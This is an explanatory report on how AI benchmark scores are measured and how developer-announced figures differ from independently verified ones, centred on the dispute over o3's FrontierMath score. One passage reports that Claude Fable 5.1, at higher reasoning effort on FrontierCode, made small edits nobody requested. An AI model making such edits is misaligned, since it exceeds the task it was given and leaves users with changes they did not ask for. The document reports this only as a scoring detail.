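# Handling AI benchmark scores that only the developer has measured

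## Who measures AI benchmark scores, and who checks them

An AI benchmark is a standardised test for AI models, made up of a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for grading the answers. A model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. Benchmarks have influenced AI research for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces a 25-year slump in the field partly to a 1987 speech-to-text benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, on which the AI of the day could not beat simple statistical methods. In 2012, a neural network far outscored the other programs on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, and set off the present wave of deep learning.

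Companies that build AI models now run many of these tests themselves and announce the results at launch. A developer-reported score is one that the model's builder has measured and announced. A verified score is one that the benchmark's maintainer, or another body independent of the developer, has obtained or formally reviewed. Independent evaluators, such as Epoch AI, ARC Prize, Artificial Analysis and METR, test models they did not build, but they cover only part of the field. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results and found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score.

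### From a question to a score

To score a model on GPQA Diamond, for example, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, evaluation software puts each question and its four possible answers into a prompt template. The template is a fixed text with instructions, such as to think step by step and to finish with a line like "Answer: B". The software sends this prompt to the model along with settings such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. The model writes out its reasoning and its answer. A small pattern-matching program then searches the text for the final letter, compares it with the answer key and awards one point or none. The software divides the total points by 198 to get the score.

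Each step involves choices, even in a test this simple. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public implementations of GPQA Diamond, which use different templates and default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1. Grading can also go wrong. Epoch AI gives no points for an answer in the wrong format, and under that rule Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, scored 15% on a test where random guessing would average 25%.

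Chance also affects scores. A model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, and a different set of similar questions would have suited it slightly better or worse. The standard error is how far chance alone typically moves a measured score from its true value. For a single run over *n* questions, with a proportion *p* of them correct, it is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which comes to 3 percentage points for a score of 77% on 198 questions. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, which reduces the error from variation between runs but not the error from the choice of questions.

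Many newer benchmarks require a model to work through a task in many steps, such as fixing a fault in real software. Scores on these benchmarks depend heavily on the program around the model, called the harness or scaffold. It includes the prompts, the tools, memory handling, and the settings of the API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, Epoch AI found that switching the harness alone changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

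The gap can be far larger. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score comes from a minimal harness that works the same way for every company's models and let Astra carry forward only the notes it saved. For the higher score, ARC Prize used features that OpenAI had designed for its own models to preserve hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations.

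A model's score also depends on test-time compute, the computation it uses to answer. A model can reason for longer or attempt a problem repeatedly, and developers offer settings for this, often called reasoning effort. With the minimal harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With OpenAI's features in place, the setting hardly mattered, and every score was between 96.7% and 99.9%. Test-time compute can also be expressed in dollars. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a preview of OpenAI's o3 model reached 76% on an earlier ARC benchmark at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task. A publicly available version later scored 53% at medium effort.

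Finally, it matters who has seen the questions. Anyone can download a public question set, so its contents may end up in a model's training data, and a developer can tune a system to it. Maintainers therefore keep back a holdout set, for which the developer does not have the answers and sometimes does not have the questions either. ARC Prize also uses a "semi-private" set of unpublished tasks, which pass through the developer's servers during a test under an agreement that the developer will retain no data. In 2024, ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* compared scores on the public and semi-private tasks. A program called icecuber scored 39% on the public tasks and 17% on the semi-private ones, while an entry by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% and 43%. Tuning may not explain all of icecuber's drop, because the public tasks are also easier.

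### Announcement, reproduction, verification, copy

A results table can contain four kinds of number that look exactly alike in print.

The developer's announcement is the usual starting point. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opens with 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. An announcement is good evidence that the company stands behind a score, but it does not alone establish who measured it. Sometimes an outside organisation has done so, as ARC Prize did when it obtained the same 99.9% in its own test.

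A reproduction is a new run by someone else who tries to obtain the reported score under the reported conditions. Anyone with access to the model and the questions can attempt one, but matching the conditions is difficult. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI's 16 runs gave 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. A gap that wide would rarely occur by chance. Epoch AI attributed it to differences in settings but could not say which, because those who publish scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature. Reuel and colleagues examined 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings that a rerun requires, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. For newer models, however, Epoch AI writes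 in *Why benchmarking is hard* that developers' GPQA Diamond scores match independent runs.

A score counts as verified when the benchmark's maintainer, or another independent body, has checked it by its own procedure. ARC Prize itself runs each selected model once on the semi-private tasks, and an academic panel reviews the method but not every result. The maintainer chooses the conditions, which may differ from the developer's, so a verified score can be well below an announced one without showing that the announcement was false. For example, ARC Prize measured both of Astra's scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. Reproducing a score may also leave the main doubt unresolved. If outsiders rerun a model on public questions and get the developer's number, they have confirmed the arithmetic and the settings, but the model may still have been trained on those questions.

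A copied figure is a score taken from another publication and placed in a new table, often beside fresh results, without being measured again. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights, using two language models to code them and a third to settle disagreements. Only 8 of the 40 gave results from rerunning the rival models under one set-up. When reports copy their comparison scores instead, a score that only the developer has measured, and only once, can appear in several companies' tables and look well supported.

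### Who the independent evaluators are

Independence here means that the evaluator did not build the model. It does not mean that no money or favours pass between the two.

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that runs benchmarks and also builds them, including FrontierMath. According to its page *Our funding*, it is funded mainly by donations, the largest of which was $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The page also lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, all of whose models Epoch AI has reason to test. The work for OpenAI includes developing FrontierMath. ARC Prize, also a nonprofit, maintains the ARC-AGI benchmarks. When it announced its verification programme, it welcomed five AI companies as sponsors and said their money would not influence testing or verification.

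METR is a nonprofit that studies how far AI agents can act on their own and what risks follow. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does use large amounts of free model access that the companies provide. Artificial Analysis is a private company with outside investors. It publishes many results for free and sells market data and custom benchmarking, which it advertises in its reports. Its published method is to test all models under the same conditions, with the same prompting strategies and grading criteria.

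These arrangements create different pressures. For example, an evaluator that depends on a developer for early access could lose that access if the two fall out, even if no money is involved. But none of these arrangements shows that a particular result is biased.

### The course of a launch

The order of events at a launch determines who knows what and when. A developer typically prepares its figures in advance and gives a few outside testers and journalists early access. It then announces the model and widens access over days or weeks, and independent results gradually follow.

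OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 was quick by this standard. The company held a closed press briefing that day, and Franzen's (2026) report for VentureBeat, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, drew on launch materials that OpenAI had supplied beforehand. OpenAI first gave access to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and through the API over the following days. About four hours after the VentureBeat report, the Chinese portal ifeng published 李 (2026), *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*, whose headline claims a nearly perfect score on an "AGI test". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's term for AI with the general abilities of a person. ARC Prize said in its own report on the result that it was not claiming Astra had reached AGI.

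Independent figures were available that same day. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put the model at 61 on its index of several benchmarks, level with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI had introduced Astra as the most intelligent model in the world. Epoch AI's index was closer to OpenAI's claim. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. The two indices combine different tests, so they can disagree even if neither evaluator made a mistake.

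After other launches, independent results take longer to appear. ARC Prize allows itself up to 30 days after a model's public release to publish a result it obtained before the release, and an evaluator without early access cannot start until the model is available. Scores measured in the first days of access can also be too low. Epoch AI found that the companies that host open models served newly released ones noticeably worse than established ones, with cut-off answers and failed requests that lower the score. For a model that the developer announces but does not release, the wait has no fixed end. After OpenAI announced a record for o3 on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he thought the company's reporting was accurate but that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" before testing the model itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math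 benchmark before setting record with o3*.

Most press reports appear within hours of the announcement, and companies time their scores accordingly. ARC Prize names product launches and start-up fundraising among the occasions on which organisations announce ARC-AGI results. Buyers choosing a model and officials assessing one consult the same scores, so a score can have most of its influence on press, buyers and policy before anyone but the developer has measured it. A later correction reaches fewer people, and often no second measurement comes. In the 98.2% that Reuel and colleagues found, the single reporting party is often an outside evaluator rather than the developer. Scores that only developers had reported were most common in benchmarks of multi-step, agentic work, at 15.1%, and rare in safety benchmarks, at 0.8%. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their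 scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. That threshold ignores sampling error, so some of the 94 differences may be noise.

### Repeat, withhold or label

An evaluator who receives a developer-reported score can repeat the measurement, withhold the number, or publish it with a label that names its origin.

Repeating the developer's test gives readers the most information, but it is also the most expensive option. ARC Prize's policy caps a semi-private run at $10,000, yet at retail prices each of the Astra runs it published cost between $17,332 and $49,791. A rerun also requires access to the model, the questions and enough of the developer's settings. Withholding the developer's score keeps a table uniform, because every figure comes from the same procedure. For the benchmarks it runs itself, Epoch AI reports only models it can test, so it has no results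 on those benchmarks for models that a company uses only internally. This leaves a gap in the table, possibly for the model readers came to look up, and they will find the developer's figure elsewhere without any warning attached.

Evaluators can publish a score with a label, such as "measured by the company, not checked by anyone else", so that readers have the number and know what sort of evidence it is. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who produce or use evaluations, and every policy participant said it matters who reported a result. Evaluators can also combine the three policies, as Epoch AI does. It repeats tests on its own benchmarks, leaves out the models it cannot run, and lists results from other organisations with the source of each figure in a separate column.

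## The o3 score on FrontierMath, from announcement to independent test

Epoch AI builds and runs the FrontierMath benchmark itself, but for almost four months the only score on it for OpenAI's o3 model came from OpenAI. Epoch AI released the benchmark on November 7, 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written original, unpublished problems for it, each with an answer that a program can check, such as an integer. The problems ranged in difficulty from hard undergraduate or olympiad questions to research that an early doctoral student might attempt. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest ones might hold AI up for several years, according to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). In the first tests, the leading models solved less than 2% of the problems.

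OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said during the livestream that every model then available scored below 2% on FrontierMath and that o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Chen described the result as internal. OpenAI's chart showed o3 at 25.2% and the previous best model at 2.0%. OpenAI did not release o3 until the following April, so outsiders could not simply rerun the test.

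### Who paid for the problems

About seven hours before the livestream, Epoch AI had posted a fifth version of its FrontierMath paper that thanked OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark. The first four versions had not acknowledged this support. In January 2025 a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, reported that many contributors had not known OpenAI was paying. Epoch AI had asked them to sign non-disclosure agreements and to keep the problems out of email and shared online editors. The post's author believed that most of them expected the questions and answers to stay private and only Epoch AI to run the benchmark. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

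Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied under the post that the contract had barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for openness. OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions, but had agreed verbally not to train models on them.

Epoch AI then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problem statements and solutions, except for a 50-problem holdout set that Epoch AI was still finalising. For that set, OpenAI would receive only the statements. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Epoch AI also acknowledged that the contract had never prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company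 was sponsoring the work.

Commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out two gaps in the verbal agreement. One asked how anyone would check that OpenAI had kept to it, since developers can train on test questions without noticing. Others noted that a ban on training does not stop a company from running each experimental model on the benchmark and keeping the changes that raise the score.

### Glazer's opinion and Epoch AI's position

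Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, commented on the score on Reddit and, more briefly, on Twitter. *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, by the economist Paul Romer, quotes and links to the Reddit comment, which Glazer posted about five days before Epoch AI published the contract terms. Glazer confirmed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had the dataset, and that Epoch AI had not yet verified the 25% claim. He wrote, "My personal opinion is that OAI's score is legit", meaning that OpenAI had not trained on the problems, and added that it had no incentive to lie about internal results. But he said Epoch AI could not vouch for OpenAI "until our independent evaluation is complete". The Twitter statement, which The Decoder quoted, also separates his own belief from Epoch AI's position.

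Glazer based his personal opinion on OpenAI's conduct and incentives, as he saw them, and had no measurement of o3. He did know the problems better than almost anyone, and he took the score seriously enough to revise his forecasts. The European AI Office employee who wrote *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* asked him about the score the day after the announcement. Glazer said he was shocked and now expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. To endorse the score, Epoch AI would have needed to run the model itself on problems that OpenAI had not seen. In January 2025 it had not done this, and the holdout set for the run was unfinished. An editor who quoted only Glazer's opinion would have implied that the benchmark's maintainer backed the score. Quoting only the refusal to vouch for it would have suggested that Epoch AI suspected OpenAI of cheating.

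Glazer thought that OpenAI had reported honestly and had not trained on the test. His opinion did not cover how much computation went into the 25% or whether customers would get the same model, and the later dispute was mostly about those two questions. He also wrote that Epoch AI would test the model on problems OpenAI had not seen before. This did not quite match the published contract terms, under which OpenAI would receive the statements of all 50 problems.

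### Epoch AI tests o3-mini and o3

The first discrepancy came with o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released before o3. OpenAI reported that o3-mini at high reasoning effort, with a Python tool for calculations, solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt. Epoch AI measured 11% with its own harness. The results also differed in how much the model's success rate depended on a problem's difficulty. OpenAI reported that it solved over 28% of the hardest tier, only slightly less than its overall score. Epoch AI, testing at medium effort, found a much higher success rate on the easiest tier than on the other two. One contributor to the benchmark complained that it was exhausting to try to find out how well a given model does on FrontierMath.

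Glazer replied in the comments on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each contained two scores, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. He did not know what had produced the higher scores. It might have been extreme amounts of computation, tools, the harness, a majority vote over many attempts, or some combination. He was fairly sure that nobody could get that performance from the public model. But he had the written reasoning from the high-scoring o3-mini run. It was extremely long, and in it the model argued with itself, caught its own mistakes and backtracked until it was confident of a solution. This is some evidence that o3-mini worked the problems out rather than recalling stored answers, but it does not show the same for o3.

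OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and on April 18 Epoch AI published its own result for the model, about 10%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that o4-mini, a newer small model, scored between 15% and 19%, and even o3-mini finished ahead of o3. The drop from 25% to about 10% is far too large for chance to explain.

Epoch AI had taken no part in OpenAI's runs, so it could only suggest reasons for the difference. The notes to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* still list three. OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal harness or more test-time compute, or the different problem sets might have affected the scores. OpenAI tested on 180 problems from a November 2024 version, and Epoch AI tested on 290 from a February 2025 version.

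The change of problems probably cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If all 180 carried over into the larger set of 290, a model that solved only those 45 again would still have scored 15.5%. Test-time compute is a more likely cause, because Chen had named it in December and Epoch AI's limits were tight. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the limit for each problem tenfold, to a million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), after noticing that models increasingly exceeded the old one. If the old limit already applied in April, o3 had about 100,000 tokens per problem.

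The model had also changed. ARC Prize, which had tested the December preview of o3 on its own puzzles, wrote that the released o3 was "a different model", tuned for chat and product use, and that every released compute tier was smaller than the version it had tested. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the production version for speed and everyday use, so benchmark results might differ. The released version also did worse than the preview on ARC Prize's tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* advised caution with results from unpublished models.

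BusinessGhana reports that OpenAI's December chart included a lower-bound score that matched what Epoch AI later measured. That score was a good estimate of how the released model would do, but the coverage concentrated on the upper figure. The Decoder, for example, described the chart as a comparison of 25.2% with 2.0%.

### The critics' case and the defence

Romer thought that Glazer had misjudged OpenAI's incentives. He argued that scientists have reason to be honest because being caught lying about a result ends their careers. But a technology company competing for an entire market needs a false claim to survive only until it has an unbeatable lead, and by the time the truth comes out, its customers have nowhere else to go. He also dismissed the planned holdout set as an illusion, because OpenAI would have the statements of the 50 problems and could hire mathematicians to solve them,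 just as Epoch AI could. Rival developers would not get the same preview. Romer predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI assess o3 independently.

His argument about incentives weakens one of Glazer's reasons for trusting the score, but it is not evidence that OpenAI lied. The prediction was half right. Epoch AI tested the o3 that OpenAI released and published a score less than half of OpenAI's, but it does not appear to have tested the version behind the December claim.

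The contributors' grievance does not depend on whether the score was accurate. Some had worked on FrontierMath because they believed it would warn the public about dangerous progress. Commenters on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* thought some mathematicians would have refused if they had known an AI company was paying and would receive the problems. Others might have charged a commercial client more than a nonprofit.

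Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on FrontierMath. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said publicly that the company had not used the data at all to guide the development of o1 or o3. The post's author, who had repeated a rumour that OpenAI used the problems for validation, conceded that the rumour was wrong if McAleese's statement was true. A commenter found the denial plausible because the mathematicians had only started writing problems around September 2024, which left little time before December. OpenAI had also published the lower score itself. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data, so the lack of evidence against OpenAI is weak support for its denial on its own. The April result is more informative, because a model that had memorised the solutions OpenAI had should have scored well above 10% on a set made up largely of those problems. That result is for the released o3,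 so it is only indirect evidence about the December version.

### The holdout results

Epoch AI completed the holdout set but does not appear to have published a score for o3 on it. In March 2025 a contributor noted that no holdout results seemed to be public, and warned readers about the name of the 290-problem set, which ends in "private". The word means only that Epoch AI has not released the problems to the public, and OpenAI could see most of them, along with their solutions. So the 10% for o3, though measured independently, did not come from the test on unseen problems that Glazer had set as his condition.

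Holdout results exist for later OpenAI models. By the time Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in the original three tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. Only Epoch AI had the other 53 solutions. In July 2025 Epoch AI had added a harder Tier 4, written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers who spent weeks on a single problem. OpenAI had access to 28 of the tier's 48 private problems, and Epoch AI withheld both the statements and the solutions of the other 20. Withholding the statements answers Romer's objection, because nobody can commission solutions to problems they have not seen.

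Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the two success rates for GPT-5.2 Pro, and Epoch AI gives them for GPT-5.4 Pro:

| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, where Epoch AI holds them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions it held, its models should do better in the middle column, but on Tier 4 they did worse. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, fits the same pattern. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight Tier 4 problems the model solved over two runs were among the 20 withheld. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did better in the middle column, but Epoch AI found neither of the model's differences statistically significant. The withheld Tier 4 problems may also be easier. Running another company's model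 on the same two groups would help to settle that, because a model whose developer had no access to the problems would have no advantage on either group.

For some models, OpenAI has carried out the runs and Epoch AI has graded the answers. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* includes 16 such runs of ChatGPT Agent. The developer still chooses the conditions of these runs, but it does not decide which answers are correct.

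### Version 2 and the present scores

FrontierMath also had errors in its questions, which neither side had raised in the o3 dispute. OpenAI found more of them than it had expected, according to Sina, and Epoch AI began an audit in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 looked for suspect problems and mathematicians reviewed them one by one. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On June 12 it released version 2, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

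Version 2 has 338 problems, 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. Twelve of the 338 are public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI keeps its exclusive access to part of the benchmark. In Epoch AI's test, the model can reason at length and run Python code, and it must submit its answer as a short program. Once it has used 660,000 of its million tokens, the harness forces it to answer in its next message. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing one earns nothing. All o3 scores come from the uncorrected problems, so they are not directly comparable with version 2 results.

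Scores on the corrected benchmark are very high. In June 2026 Epoch AI measured Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch used its standard harness and maximum reasoning effort. GPT-5.5 reached about 75% on Tier 4. In September OpenAI reported 97.6% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra, which its launch post rounds to 98%. Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so 97.6% means 40 correct answers.

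The comparison scores in that launch post were less stable. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. The Tier 4 score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within about three hours, a difference of four answers on 41 problems, and was 83% the next day. Astra's score stayed the same. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate of available performance.

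On September 12, Sina reported that Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI now considered the tier saturated. A problem counts as solved if any model has solved it in any attempt, so Astra did not necessarily solve them all in one run. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that last problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

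By then Epoch AI had turned to problems that nobody had solved. It announced a first collection of them in January 2026 and FrontierMath Erdős on September 1, according to its page *AI in math*. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes the newer benchmark, which consists of 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them for their mathematical interest and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra settled two of the 68, and the four other models tested settled none. No sponsor could own an answer key, because the problems had no known solutions when Epoch AI assembled the benchmark.

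## Reading the developer's report: what exactly was measured

Much of the argument over o3 concerned details of the test that OpenAI had not published with its score. A reader who has such details can turn a headline number into a claim that a test could show to be wrong. There are seven to look for, in this order:

1. the model version and its reasoning level
2. the benchmark version and the questions the developer ran
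3. the number of attempts and how the developer combined them
4. the harness and tools
5. the grader
6. the error bars
7. the source of the competitors' scores

Developers rarely put all seven in one place. The launch post gives the score, and the rest may be in footnotes, in a system card (a long document on a model's testing and safety) or on a separate page. For example, Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) refers readers elsewhere for its evaluation methods.

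### Model version and reasoning level

The same model can score differently in different configurations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same trained model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Only vetted customers can use Mythos directly. In its GPT-6 Astra launch post, OpenAI lists Mythos scores under the Fable name for two benchmarks and explains this in the last footnote.

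A benchmark score sometimes includes work done by a second model. When Fable 5.1's safety filters block a request, Anthropic can send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, a process called fallback. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 three times on each of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and data tasks that require software tools. Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work in 11 of the 324 trials. The filters ended another four trials, which counted as failures. The published 77.8% is therefore a score for Fable 5.1 with occasional fallback to Opus 4.8.

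Companies also choose the reasoning level by different rules. Anthropic ran most of its tests at maximum effort, whereas OpenAI reports "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best score from any setting. These rules can produce different scores. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort, because at higher settings it made small, unrequested edits that the grader penalised. Choosing the best of several settings also tends to select lucky runs. If five settings had the same true score, and their measurements had independent errors with a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the five would be about 2.3 points too high on average.

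### Benchmark version and missing questions

Maintainers often release new versions of a benchmark under the same name. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, the product page for a model released in September 2026, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while OpenAI reports 37.3% for the same model on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Developers sometimes make their own versions. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the 71 problem statements in CritPt, a physics benchmark, and reports the result as "CritPT-Corrected".

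A developer may also leave questions out. For o3, OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Suppose a model scores 70% on those 477, which is about 334 correct answers. Its score on the full benchmark would be 66.8% (334/500) if it failed all 23 missing problems and 71.4% (357/500) if it solved them all. In general, if a developer runs *m* of *n* questions and the model gets a proportion *p* of those *m* right, the full score lies between *pm*/*n* and (*pm* + *n* − *m*)/*n*.

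This range isn't due to chance, so it comes on top of the standard error. Where the full score falls within it depends on why the developer dropped the problems. If some would not run on the company's computers, they may be about as hard as the rest, and 70% is a fair estimate. If the developer dropped problems that its models kept failing, the full score is probably near the bottom of the range. Scores from two models on the same 477 problems are still comparable, but a rival's 69% on all 500 could be better or worse than this 70%.

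The range is much wider for ProgramBench, in which a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form and its documentation. Anthropic scored Fable 5.1 at 87.6% on 166 of the 200 tasks, so the score on all 200 could be anywhere from 72.7% to 89.7%. Anthropic sensibly left out the other 34 tasks because even the original program failed more than a tenth of their hidden tests. But the 87.6% isn't comparable with a score for all 200 tasks.

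Failed runs cause the same problem on a smaller scale. The public Toolathlon leaderboard gives Claude Sonnet 5 71.6%, while Anthropic reports 74.7%. The software produced no output in 8 of the leaderboard's 324 runs, and the maintainers counted these as failures. Excluding them raises the leaderboard score to 73.4%, and Anthropic attributes the rest of the gap to normal variation between runs.

### Attempts and how to combine them

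Single-attempt accuracy, often written pass@1, is the share of individual attempts that are correct. Developers often average it over several runs, which makes the figure steadier but does not tend to raise it. Best-of-*k*, or pass@*k*, counts a question as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Majority voting grades only the most common answer to each question.

Suppose a model answers five questions three times each:

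| Question | Correct answer | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 21 | 20 | 24 | 20 |

Eight of the 15 attempts are correct, so single-attempt accuracy is 53%. The most common answer is right for questions 1, 2 and 3, so majority voting gives 60%. The model answers every question except the last correctly at least once, so best-of-3 gives 80%. A developer that ran the test only once could have got 40% from the first attempt or 60% from either of the others.

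A customer could use majority voting, at three times the cost, as long as the answers are short enough to match. But voting can discard a correct answer, as it does on question 4, where only one attempt is right. Best-of-*k* requires someone to know which attempt is right, which is realistic if the task comes with its own check, such as a formal proof. Otherwise the customer has three answers and no way to choose. Some developers use "best-of-*k*" for a different procedure, in which a program picks the most promising attempt without seeing the answer key. That score cannot be higher than pass@*k* on the same attempts.

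Best-of-*k* scores can rise quickly with *k*. If a model has a chance *q* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. At *q* = 0.3, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 94%. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the problems in SRE-Bench, a test of analysing compiled software, in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

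The choice can also change which model comes first. On Toolathlon, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scores 77.8% on a single attempt, solves 81.5% of tasks at least once in three trials, and solves 73.1% all three times. Claude Opus 5 has the highest single-attempt score, at 80.6%, but the older Opus 4.8 leads on tasks solved at least once, at 88.0%. Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are tied on tasks solved all three times.

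### Harness, grader and error bars

A reader should note the harness's name and version, its tools, any limits on time or tokens, and any extra instructions to the model. Changing the harness can shift a score by many points, as Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 results show. On Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, Anthropic measured Fable 5.1 at 42.6% without tools and 86.2% when it could crop images and run code.

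A single added instruction can affect a comparison as close as the one on FrontierCode's extended set, where Astra scored 64.5% and Fable 5.1 scored 63.6%. OpenAI ran Astra with a message that included the advice to "avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity", and said it had not optimised the wording for the test. Fable 5.1 lost points at high effort for making the kind of unwanted edits this advice discourages. Anthropic found that a similar instruction reduced those edits, but published its scores without it.

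The grader may be an answer key, a set of software tests, a human expert or another AI model. According to Anthropic, the paper that introduced DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, showed that switching to a different AI judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing how the systems rank. The scoring rule can matter even more. On a benchmark of legal work, the documents Fable 5.1 produced met 90.8% of the individual criteria on average, but the same documents met every criterion in only 19.1% of the tasks.

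An error bar is useful only if the reader knows what uncertainty it covers. Anthropic gives standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 3.5 to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, after at least 660 trials per model on each. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, and a given model solves two-thirds of them either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time, so more trials on those tasks would do little to reduce the error. For the legal benchmark, Anthropic writes "± 0.92, n=5" without saying whether the 0.92 is a standard error or a wider interval.

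### Where the competitors' scores come from

A launch table may contain only one column of new results, even if it looks like a single experiment. Anthropic generally takes other companies' scores from their publications or from public leaderboards, and runs some tests itself. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* takes competitors' scores from their developers unless it notes otherwise. For its first Muse Spark model, Meta used the more favourable of the competitor's own score and Meta's rerun, according to its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*. This rule prevents a badly run retest from lowering a competitor's score, but it also mixes different test conditions in one row.

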